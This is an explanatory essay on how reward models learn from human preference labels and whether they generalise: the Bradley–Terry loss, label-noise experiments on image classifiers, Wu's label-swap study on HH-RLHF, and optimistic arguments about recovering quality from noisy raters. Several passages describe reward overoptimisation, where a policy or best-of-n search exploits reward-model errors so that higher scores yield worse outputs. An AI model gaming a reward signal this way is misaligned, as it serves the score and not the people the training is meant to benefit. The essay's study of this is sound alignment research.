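# Whether reward models generalise well from human preference labels

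## How a reward model learns from preference labels

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Developers of language models build one because much of what they want from a model, such as tact or a faithful summary, has no formula, and because people cannot rate every response that a training run produces. Developers instead ask people to compare a limited number of responses, train the reward model to predict those choices, and use its scores in place of human judgments from then on. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

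Each recorded choice is a preference label. The reward model's score is useful only if the model generalises, meaning that what it learned from tens of thousands of labels holds for responses that nobody rated. That depends on what the model picked up from the labels. Raters make both random and systematic mistakes, and the responses they prefer often share features, such as length, that are not the reason they are better.

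### From a comparison to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. Raters then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair is a preference label, which records which of the two responses the rater preferred for that prompt. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

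The reward model started as the fine-tuned language model. Its last layer, which produces words, was removed, and the network was trained to output a single number instead. The reward model could therefore draw on what GPT-3 had learned from internet text as well as on the preference labels. It had 6 billion parameters and scored responses from models with up to 175 billion.

A label records a choice and no number, so something has to connect choices to scores. Usually this is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, name as the most common option. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

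P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores one point above B, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. At two points the prediction is 88%. Training then looks for the network weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

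loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

| Score of chosen response minus score of rejected one | Predicted chance of the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |

The size of a pair's gradient on the score gap is one minus the probability that the network gave to the rater's choice. The gradient is 0.12 if the network scored that choice two points above the other response, and 0.88, about seven times as large, if it scored it two points below. The larger gradient applies whether the network or the rater was mistaken.

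Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses and 73 choose A. The average loss is then lowest when A's score is about one point higher, because the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. The gap therefore measures how reliably raters pick A, not how much better A is. A misspelt name that every rater notices can produce a wider gap than a dangerous error that half of them miss. A dataset rarely has 100 labels for one pair. With only one or a few, the network has to pool evidence from similar pairs, and its scores depend heavily on which similarities it uses.

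The formula also assumes that raters' preferences are consistent with each other. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each pair's reward scores differ by one point. A therefore scores two points above C, and the model must predict that raters choose A over C 88% of the time. The actual rate may differ if raters have different tastes.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change the loss, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had done the same with reference summaries of Reddit posts in an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Raters never compare responses to different prompts, so a response that scores 3 on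 one prompt may well be worse than one that scores 1 on another.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model leaves the policy, the language model that writes the responses, unchanged. In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies this to software agents that have done harm while operating a computer. A language model drafts several plans to repair the harm, and a reward model trained on human comparisons of such plans selects among them.

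Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, over a great many rounds. With nothing to hold it back, the policy can drift towards text unlike anything the raters saw, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward for response y is

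R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started as, and β sets how heavy the penalty is. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained.

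*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives the known solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. A constant added to all scores for a prompt cancels in the rescaling, so it doesn't matter here that the scores have no fixed zero. If A scores one point higher than B, the ratio of A's probability to B's is multiplied by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Actual training runs stop well short of the ideal policy, but the arithmetic gives some idea of how a modest error in the score can cause a large change in behaviour.

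### Where learned reward models are still in use

A lot of training now uses no learned score. If a maths problem has a known answer, or a program comes with tests, a short script can check the response. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats maths and coding as the usual domains for such verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, follows the usual division, with rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and RLHF for those that are hard to verify.

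Chat, advice, tone and most writing are subjective, and *R-Align*, by Lai, Huang and colleagues, says RLHF "remains indispensable" for such tasks. Recent practice is mostly consistent with this. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, which NVIDIA published in October 2026, describes training that sends each sample to a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. NVIDIA's developers also trained a separate chat model, primarily by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. They then trained the Super model to imitate both this model and specialist models for reasoning, software tasks and vision.

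Many reward models are now generative, meaning that a language model writes an assessment before giving its score or verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) goes through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. Generative reward models still learn from human comparisons. NVIDIA trained the one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) largely on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, and on votes from the public chatbot arena LMArena. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports training a generative reward model on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above, and *GLM-5* (2026) combines generative reward models with fixed rules and other learned scorers.

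DeepSeek-V4 departs furthest from the classic recipe. Its developers replaced the scalar reward model with the policy itself, which judges responses using rubrics (written lists of criteria) and only a small set of human annotations. Its judgments therefore depend mostly on the rubrics and its own reasoning, rather than on raters' labels. Other generative reward models are still rewarded in training for agreeing with the labels, so the question of how well they generalise from those labels remains, as it did for earlier reward models.

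### Three things the score might track

The developer wants the score to track quality, meaning how good a response is by the standard the developer wants raters to apply. But the labels come from raters' judgement, which may not meet that standard. The score could also track a surface cue instead of quality. A surface cue is an easily detected feature that correlates with being preferred in the training data but doesn't make a response better.

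In practice, raters' judgements don't always match the quality of what they rate. Stiennon and colleagues recall an earlier project in which raters thought highly of summaries that the researchers found fairly poor, so they trained their own raters closely and kept checking how often the raters agreed with the researchers. Instructions can also make labels differ from what researchers want. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the team really cared about.

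Lai and colleagues give a pair of responses that shows how hard it is to tell apart the candidate explanations for a preference. A user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Response A, the preferred one, sympathises, tells the user not to be too hard on themselves, and offers a few tips as bullet points. Response B is a single paragraph that explains that anxiety about public speaking involves the amygdala and recommends practice and exposure therapy.

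A reward model that scores how well a response helps this particular user would put A first, because A deals with the user's distress and then gives advice the user can act on. If the raters like anything reassuring, deserved or not, a reward model that has learned their taste would also put A first. So would one that counts bullet points. All three models predict the label, so no number of pairs like this one can distinguish between them.

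If the bullet points are moved from response A to response B, the model that counts bullets switches to B, while the quality model and the model of the raters' taste still prefer A. A rater's label on that pair gives training the evidence it needs to distinguish the bullet counter from the other two. Separating quality from the raters' taste is harder. Suppose a user who had not prepared at all asks whether the audience was to blame, and the two responses are a soothing yes and a kind no. The quality model picks the no, but the model of the raters' taste picks the yes, as would the raters themselves. Their label on this pair is therefore wrong, and training on it moves the network further from quality. More labels from the same people can expose a model's reliance on a surface cue, but not a mistake that those people share.

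Generative reward models write down their reasons, which partly shows how they reach their verdicts. Lai and colleagues compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on the HelpSteer3 benchmark. The two agreed with the human label almost equally often (74.1% and 74.7% of the time). But when the verdict was right, RRM-32B's reasons failed to match a reference explanation much more often than Qwen3-14B's (59.0% of cases against 40.0%). These percentages are rough, because another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, compiled the reference explanations and did the matching, and because a stated reason may not be what produced the verdict.

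### Four meanings of "generalises"

A claim that a reward model generalises can mean several things, and the same model can do well on one and badly on another.

Generalisation most often means accuracy on held-out pairs, which are comparisons from the same dataset that the developer kept out of training. For each of two datasets, Verhoeven and colleagues trained one reward model design 25 times on different samples, so that each pair was used for training in 20 runs and held out of the other five. In both datasets, the models ranked most pairs correctly whether or not they had trained on them. This is good evidence that the models did more than memorise their training pairs, but it is no evidence against their having relied on a cue such as the number of bullet points, since a cue that goes with preferred responses in the training pairs will generally do so in held-out pairs from the same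 source.

Generalising can also mean predicting the choices of new raters. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the fifth group, against 72.4% on the raters whose labels were used in training. The drop is small, given that two training raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. But OpenAI had screened and instructed all the raters in the same way, so any error that the screening or instructions encouraged would have appeared in the fifth group's labels too.

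A reward model may also be used on new kinds of prompt or response, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was trained only on summaries of Reddit posts, yet it agreed with raters on summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, while raters agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. Both tasks were summarisation, so the result does not show that the model would do as well on a different task, such as judging medical advice.

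The remaining meaning of generalisation concerns responses produced by optimising against the score itself, whether by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning. These responses are selected for high scores, and some score well because the reward model is wrong about them. An error that affects one response in a thousand barely lowers accuracy on held-out pairs, but a best-of-1,000 search has a 63% chance of drawing at least one affected response, and it will keep that response if the error inflates the score enough. Stiennon and colleagues observed this problem with an earlier version of their reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually raters liked the higher-scoring summaries less.

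## Meaningful and arbitrary labels in learning theory

A training label can be related to its input or arbitrary. If a dataset labels photographs of cats "cat" and photographs of lorries "lorry", a rule connects each image to its label, and the rule also holds for photographs outside the dataset. If someone shuffles the labels among the photographs, the pairs become arbitrary, because only the training list connects an image to its label. Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, call the link that shuffling destroys "associative" structure. The images still have edges and textures after shuffling, but a network can't generalise to new images without associative structure.

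Some preference labels are meaningful, as when a rater picks the response that answers the question, and others are arbitrary, as when a rater clicks the wrong button. Researchers have mostly studied such mixtures using images, because they know the images' correct labels and can corrupt as many as they like.

### One network, two sets of labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a randomly chosen class and trained the same networks again.

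| Network | True labels: training images | True labels: new images | Random labels: training images | Random labels: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

Guessing would get 10% of the new images right. Fitting the random labels took only somewhat longer, and the researchers did not have to adjust the training settings. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

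These results were hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of why networks generalise, which was that something limits the functions they can learn. One measure of that limit, Rademacher complexity, is based on how well the best function in a class can match random labels. The less a class can match them, the smaller the possible gap between its training error and its test error. But these networks match random labels almost perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is near its maximum and the theory doesn't rule out any test error. The network and the images were the same in both runs, so the difference between 86% and 10% must come from the labels. A reward model that ranks all its training pairs correctly may therefore have learned something general or nothing at all, and a developer can't tell which from its training accuracy.

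Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on data in which each label had some chance of being replaced by a random class. The networks always fitted the whole training set, including the wrong labels. Their error on new images rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. So a network can learn whatever rule remains in the labels and memorise the exceptions in the same training run.

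In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks that differed in their random starting weights. When trained on CIFAR-10's true labels, the networks largely agreed with each other on new images. When they were all trained on the same random labels, they agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images each network became more confident as training went on while disagreeing more with the others. The class predicted for a new image depended on the starting weights, and across them the predictions were spread evenly over all ten classes. The networks that memorised random labels therefore can't all have been giving each new image the label of the most similar training image, because that would have made them agree.

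This finding comes from small networks trained on one dataset. If it carries over to reward models, disagreement between separately trained models is a sign that the labels did not determine the answer. Agreement shows only that the labels favoured one answer, which may be wrong.

Networks that memorise random labels still learn something general about their inputs. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, found that the first layer's weights line up with the main directions in which the images vary. Networks first trained on random labels often learned a second set of images faster, though under other settings they learned it more slowly. Attri and Guth found that networks needed fewer passes over each example to memorise it when the dataset was larger, even when the images were random pixels with nothing in common.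 They do not know why, but the result suggests that a network does not simply store each label separately.

### Patterns before noise

If networks can memorise everything, it matters when in training they do so. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a network 100 times from different starting points, each time for a single pass over the data. With real data, the network got some images right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run, while with random data the images were much closer to equally hard. Some real images evidently fit patterns that the network learns early, which would not happen if it were memorising them one by one.

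Arpit and colleagues corrupted between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels.

In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images with half of the labels permuted. At first, the networks put many mislabelled images in their correct class, even though they were being trained to predict the wrong one. They memorised the wrong labels later, mostly in their last layers. Resetting the last few layers to their weights from earlier in training restored much of the lost generalisation.

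Much of this order comes from the gradients. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes how mislabelled examples pull the weights in inconsistent directions, so their effects partly cancel, while examples that share a pattern pull in the same direction. Once the network has learned the pattern, the loss is low on correctly labelled examples and high on mislabelled ones. The preference loss also has its largest gradients where a label contradicts the model's scores, so flipped labels account for a growing share of the updates in a long training run.

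Stopping training early is one remedy. Another is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout could limit the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. But both remedies preserve the patterns the network learns first, which are simple and common to many examples. If raters favour long answers, length is about as simple and common a pattern as a preference dataset can contain, so early stopping would not remove it.

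### When memorising a rare case helps

It would be natural to conclude that a network should never memorise. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that for many realistic datasets the best possible learner has to. He defines how far a training algorithm memorises the label of example i as

mem(i) = P(correct on i | trained on all the data) − P(correct on i | trained on all the data except i)

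where "correct" means matching the recorded label, and the probabilities are over the randomness in training. If a network gets an example right 95% of the time when it trains on it and 15% of the time when it doesn't, the value is 0.8. An example whose label follows from the others has a value near zero.

Feldman's argument starts from the fact that many datasets have a long tail, in which rare types of example together make up a large share of the total. Photographs of birds include many species, angles and backgrounds, and a dataset of n photographs will contain only one example of some combinations. If such a combination makes up about 1/n of all bird photographs, memorising its single example should improve predictions on others like it. If the combination is far rarer, memorising the example gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner has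 to memorise all the single examples, including outliers and some wrong labels, to be sure of getting the useful ones.

He calculates the increase in error for the Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed distribution in which the frequency of the i-th most common type is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. A learner that fits none of these has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is around 15% when there are ten classes.

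In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of standard image datasets and comparing the networks that had seen a given image with those that hadn't. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The difference is small, but if memorised labels were just noise, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random images. They also found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the total, on which accuracy depended noticeably on at least one particular memorised image of the same class, and for 1,298 of these it was only one. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples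 can also help a model with new combinations of their features.

Preference data probably has a long tail too. A dataset might contain only one comparison of two Welsh translations, and a reward model that memorised which one the rater preferred could do better on the next Welsh prompt. But this only works if the recorded label is more likely right than wrong, which Feldman assumes. He also notes that when a type of example is common, the model can learn the right answer from the other examples, so memorising a wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising may hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. Both points matter more for preferences than for photographs, because InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other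 only 72.6% of the time, and the labels in image benchmarks are much more reliable.

### How much random error a network can absorb

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how many wrong labels a network can tolerate. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more copies of these images with random labels. On MNIST, with 100 random labels for every clean one, a convolutional network classified 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a large network stayed above 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every clean one. On ImageNet, with five for every clean one, the correct category was among the network's top five predictions over 70% of the time.

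The MNIST result is possible because the correct digit is still the most common label. Of every 101 labels for a digit, one is clean and 100 are random. About ten of the random labels are correct by chance, so the correct digit gets about 11 labels, while each of the nine wrong digits gets about ten. This small margin is consistent across thousands of images, and the random labels roughly cancel in each training step.

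The result holds only if the correct label remains the most likely one. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by skewing the errors towards particular wrong classes, with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. The skew made little difference until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. They also let the errors depend on the true class but not on the particular image, so a 4 could often be labelled 9, but sloppily written 4s were no more likely to be mislabelled than neat ones. None of the errors were chosen to mislead the network. There also have to be enough clean labels. The network needed about 2,000 to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST with ten noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 with 50.

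Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as more labels were corrupted, but their corrupted labels replaced correct ones, so the number of correct labels also fell. Rolnick and colleagues kept that number fixed and found that removing correct labels does more damage than adding wrong ones. For the same amount of data, clean labels were still always better.

Accuracy also only measures whether the correct class gets the highest probability. With 100 random labels for every clean one, a network that matched the label distribution perfectly would give the correct digit a probability of about 11%, barely above the 10% expected by chance. That is enough to classify digits, but reinforcement learning uses the size of the gap between a reward model's scores as well as which score is higher.

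*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) compares random label errors with errors that depend on the image. The researchers changed 20% of the labels in each condition, either at random or in clusters of similar images that all received the same wrong label. Networks were robust to the random errors because most of the images similar to a mislabelled one had correct labels. They were not robust to the clustered errors, because the wrong label was in the majority within each cluster.

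### Random flips of a preference

The effect of random label error on a preference can be worked out exactly. Suppose a careful rater would choose response A over B with probability p, and that each recorded label then flips with probability e, whatever the responses contain. The record shows A if the rater chose A and the label didn't flip, or if the rater chose B and it did:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

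If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, then q = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Raters who would choose A 90% of the time appear to choose it 74% of the time. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

When e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so q is on the same side of one half as p and the recorded majority still favours the response that careful raters would favour. When e equals one half, both responses in every pair are equally likely to be recorded as preferred. When e is above one half, every majority preference is reversed.

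When labels are flipped at a rate e, finding the better of two nearly equal responses takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would with no flips. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

Flipped labels also compress the scores. If a fifth of the labels flip, a 90% preference is recorded as 74%, which under the Bradley–Terry model reduces the gap between the two scores from 2.20 points to 1.05. However much better one response is, its recorded share can't exceed 80%, so the gap can't exceed 1.39. Large gaps therefore shrink by more than small ones.

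Because of this uneven shrinking, flipped preferences may not fit a single Bradley–Terry scale, even if the original ones did. Suppose careful raters choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. The model then implies that they choose A over C 98.8% of the time. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the recorded figures become 74%, 74% and 79%. A figure of 74% corresponds to a score gap of about 1.05, and two such gaps imply 89% for A over C, not the recorded 79%. No set of scores reproduces all three figures. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best fit puts neighbouring responses about 0.82 apart, which predicts 69% for each neighbouring pair and 84% for A over C, and still ranks the three responses correctly.

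Random flips can reverse the order of responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose response A is 4.4 points better than C, and a new response D is 5 points better than C. Raters compare A with B, B with C, and D only with C. After 20% of the labels are flipped, the fitted scores put D 1.36 points above C but A 2.09 points above C, by way of B, so A now ranks ahead of D. This reversal requires large gaps, since small ones all shrink by about the same factor, and a real reward model can also use the text of the responses. Still, random flips preserve the order within each compared pair, which is a weaker property than preserving a reward model's whole scale.

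### An error that follows a rule

Now suppose raters make no careless mistakes but like long answers. They judge quality correctly, then unintentionally add half a point for every 100 words.

| Response | Quality | Words | Length bonus | Score in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 100 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 300 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

On quality alone, A is half a point ahead and raters would choose it 62% of the time. The bonus puts B half a point ahead, so raters choose B 62% of the time instead.

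More labels make random flips less of a problem, but here they bring the estimate closer to the wrong answer. With 100 labels on this pair, the share for B would usually be between 53% and 72%. With 10,000, it would usually be between 61% and 63%, and the developer would be nearly certain that B is better.

Checking the labels for consistency doesn't reveal the error either, because the raters' choices fit a Bradley–Terry scale exactly, with each response scoring its quality plus 0.005 per word. Random flips worsen the fit to a single scale, even though they mostly preserve the ranking. The raters' preference for length can reverse the ranking without affecting the fit. Held-out accuracy also favours the wrong reward model. A model that had learned the raters' taste would match 62% of new labels for this pair, while one that had learned quality would match only 38%.

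These labels are not arbitrary in the sense used for the photographs, because a rule connects the responses to the labels and also holds for new responses. A network should learn that rule readily and apply it well to responses it hasn't seen, and twenty reward models trained from different starting weights would probably agree with each other. But the rule is based on something other than quality. Good generalisation shows that a reward model has found something in the labels that carries over to new pairs, and whether that is the correct target depends on what the raters were responding to.

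### Swapped labels in reward models

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a random-label experiment on reward models, alongside a study of human raters. The experiment used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons between chatbot responses, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs and left the test pairs unchanged. At each swap rate, Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) five times and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) three times, with one pass over the data per run.

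The table shows the factor 1 − 2e from the flip formula alongside Wu's figures for the loss of accuracy on test pairs and for the correlation between a response's score and its length.

| Labels swapped | Preference signal left (1 − 2e) | Accuracy lost, in points | Correlation of score with length (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.22 |
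| 30% | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Accuracy barely fell until the labels were close to useless. DeBERTa still ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly with 30% of its labels swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%. The average score margin (the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's) fell at much lower swap rates. In Wu's fitted curves, it halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

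Wu takes this as a warning that the standard measure misses serious damage, which is partly fair. With 10% of labels swapped, the model's ranking flipped on 11% of test pairs, and with 30% swapped it flipped on 20%, far more than the small losses of accuracy suggest. But this is also roughly what the flip formula predicts, since random flips shrink the gaps without changing the order. The model became less confident but did not learn the opposite preference. Its confident mistakes did not become more common, while its confident correct rankings fell from 39% of test pairs with clean labels to almost none with 50% swapped.

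The halving points fit the formula less well. A learner that matched the flipped probabilities exactly would lose half its margin by the time 25% of labels were swapped, at the latest. DeBERTa's halving point is within that limit but Gemma's is beyond it, so at 32.6% swaps Gemma's scores were further apart than its labels justified. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, but it's hard to say whether size is the reason when the two networks also differ in design.

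The reliance on length grew, but by less than Wu's headline comparison suggests. He compares a correlation of 0.16 for the clean model with 0.39 when 50% of labels were swapped. The first is a Pearson correlation, which depends on how far apart the scores are, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their ranks. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 at 30% swaps and fell to 0.15 at 50%, where all the scores were close to zero. The Spearman correlation of 0.39 is still curious because labels swapped at 50% contain no information about length, so the tendency to rank by length must have come from the network or from chance in training.

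Wu also compared random swaps with targeted ones, at a fixed rate of 30%. Swapping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both networks, and DeBERTa's rankings flipped on 40% of test pairs. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins left the signal mostly intact, and DeBERTa's rankings flipped on 23%, close to the 20% for random swaps. Wu concludes that errors on pairs with small margins do the most harm, and one would expect raters to make their errors on those pairs.

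Wu found that swapping the labels on close pairs did more damage than swapping them on clear pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. If raters choose a response 52% of the time, swapping every label on the pair only changes the figure to 48%, but if they choose it 90% of the time, the swap changes it to 10%. Swapping the clear pairs should therefore do more damage, and Wu does not explain why it did less. Only half of his evidence supports his broader claim that structured errors are far worse than random ones, because swapping the clear pairs was just as structured and did about as much harm as swapping at random. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

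Finally, Wu used the corrupted reward models for best-of-n. A separate language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the one it scored highest from up to 64 of them, and a "gold" judge scored the selected response. Selecting with the clean reward model improved the gold score by 0.335 over a random pick. The gain shrank as corruption rose and was effectively zero at 50% swaps. But every reward model, including the one trained at 50% swaps, gave its selected responses higher scores as n increased.

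The second observation is little cause for alarm, because the highest of n scores rises with n even if the scores are random numbers, and no method could have gained anything from labels swapped half the time. The gradual loss at lower swap rates is a more useful finding, because it shows that random label error can make selection worse well before accuracy collapses.

Wu acknowledges that he used only one dataset, HH-RLHF, and did no reinforcement learning. He also notes that his networks are small compared with the reward models developers typically use, which he puts at 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters. HH-RLHF's raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, and Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were noise.

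The choice of judge is a bigger limitation. The gold judge was the reward model trained on the unswapped HH-RLHF labels, so the best-of-n test measures how far the corrupted models drifted from those labels and is only weak evidence about quality. If the HH-RLHF raters were biased towards long answers, the gold judge would share that bias, and a reward model that had learned it too would have passed the test.

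## The case that reward models recover quality from noisy labels

Random label errors mostly leave the ranking of responses intact, but a bias that most raters share can reverse it. Raters do share some biases, so the fact that random errors tend to average out isn't enough to show that reward models recover quality. The optimistic case also depends on what the network learned before training on preference labels, how hard the raters' task is, and how far developers let the policy move from its starting point.

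This case combines arguments from several sources, none of which makes all of it. Much of it comes from Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, in which Simplicia, an optimist, and Doomimir, a pessimist, argue about whether training can make AI systems behave well. Simplicia's views aren't necessarily Davis's. He continued to write as Simplicia in the comments, where another commenter wrote as Doomimir. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose make related arguments in *AI is easy to control* (2023), as does Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). They all care mainly about how the trained AI system will behave, and about the reward model as one step towards that.

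### Raters' errors cancel

Simplicia starts from experiments in which networks learned to read digits even though random labels far outnumbered correct ones. She asks why biased ratings would reduce performance more than slightly if networks tolerate that much noise. She accepts that the correct label must still be more common than any other single label.

Commenters disagreed about how much this shows. One pointed out that accuracy fell to about 50% once a wrong label was as common as the right one, so a network should learn whatever error most raters make. Another replied that frequently labelling 1s as 7s is a systematic error that is simple to describe, and that networks coped with such errors as long as the wrong labels were in the minority. These claims are compatible, since a reward model can ignore a bias that affects a minority of raters but not one that affects most of them.

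Random label flips provably cancel out, but it is an empirical assumption that most raters are right about nearly every kind of pair. Experts could refute it by rechecking a sample of pairs at length and finding many where the majority chose the worse response. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* gives reasons to expect some such errors. Annotators have gaps in their knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases, and reward models trained on their labels often give more weight to length or agreement with the user than to factual correctness.

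### The network already has the concept

A reward model starts as a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that this plausibly gives AI systems many human-like representations, since they have to understand early on what people mean by "helpfulness" or "honesty". If so, the preference labels only have to indicate which of the network's existing concepts the score should follow, rather than teach it what helpfulness is.

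Selecting a concept the network already has can take few labels, even when some are wrong. Suppose the network has 1,000 candidate concepts and the developer wants one of them. If every label is correct and rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten labels are enough. If 20% of labels flip at random, each carries at most 0.28 bits of information instead of one, and the minimum rises to about 36 labels. With a million candidates, it is about 72. Real comparisons don't divide the candidates so neatly, but InstructGPT's raters ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, so each comparison could be much less informative and the total could still be enough.

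The calculation assumes that training will settle on the intended candidate. As evidence that it can, Simplicia cites a small network trained on some of the addition problems in modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network learned to place the numbers around a circle and find the sum by trigonometry, a method that also gave the right answers to problems outside the training set. Far more functions fit only the training problems than fit all of them, so someone who just counted functions would have predicted that the network would fail on the rest.

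Doomimir replies that arithmetic has one consistent solution, while messier tasks don't. Simplicia cites word2vec and FastText, two programs that represent words as lists of numbers. They use different code and learned from different text, and their numbers look unrelated. But describing each word by its similarity to a shared set of reference words makes the two sets of representations look extremely similar, so English itself seems to determine most of the structure.

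These examples are good evidence that networks can find the rule behind consistent data. They are weaker evidence about preference labels, because the arithmetic data contained no systematic mistakes for the network to learn.

Pope and Belrose add that human values can't be very complicated, since almost everyone in a society learns them as a child, and that people's innate drives are simple. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that if they mean a reward model will capture those drives, they are mistaken, because it approximates the preferences of human adults. On his account, the innate drive behind laughter involves hormone levels and signals in the hypothalamus, and it bears little resemblance to an adult's sense of humour. His objection removes the argument from simple drives but doesn't refute this step, since adult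 preferences are closer to what developers want. Byrnes says he might even agree that reward models capture adult preferences well, if someone argued for it directly.

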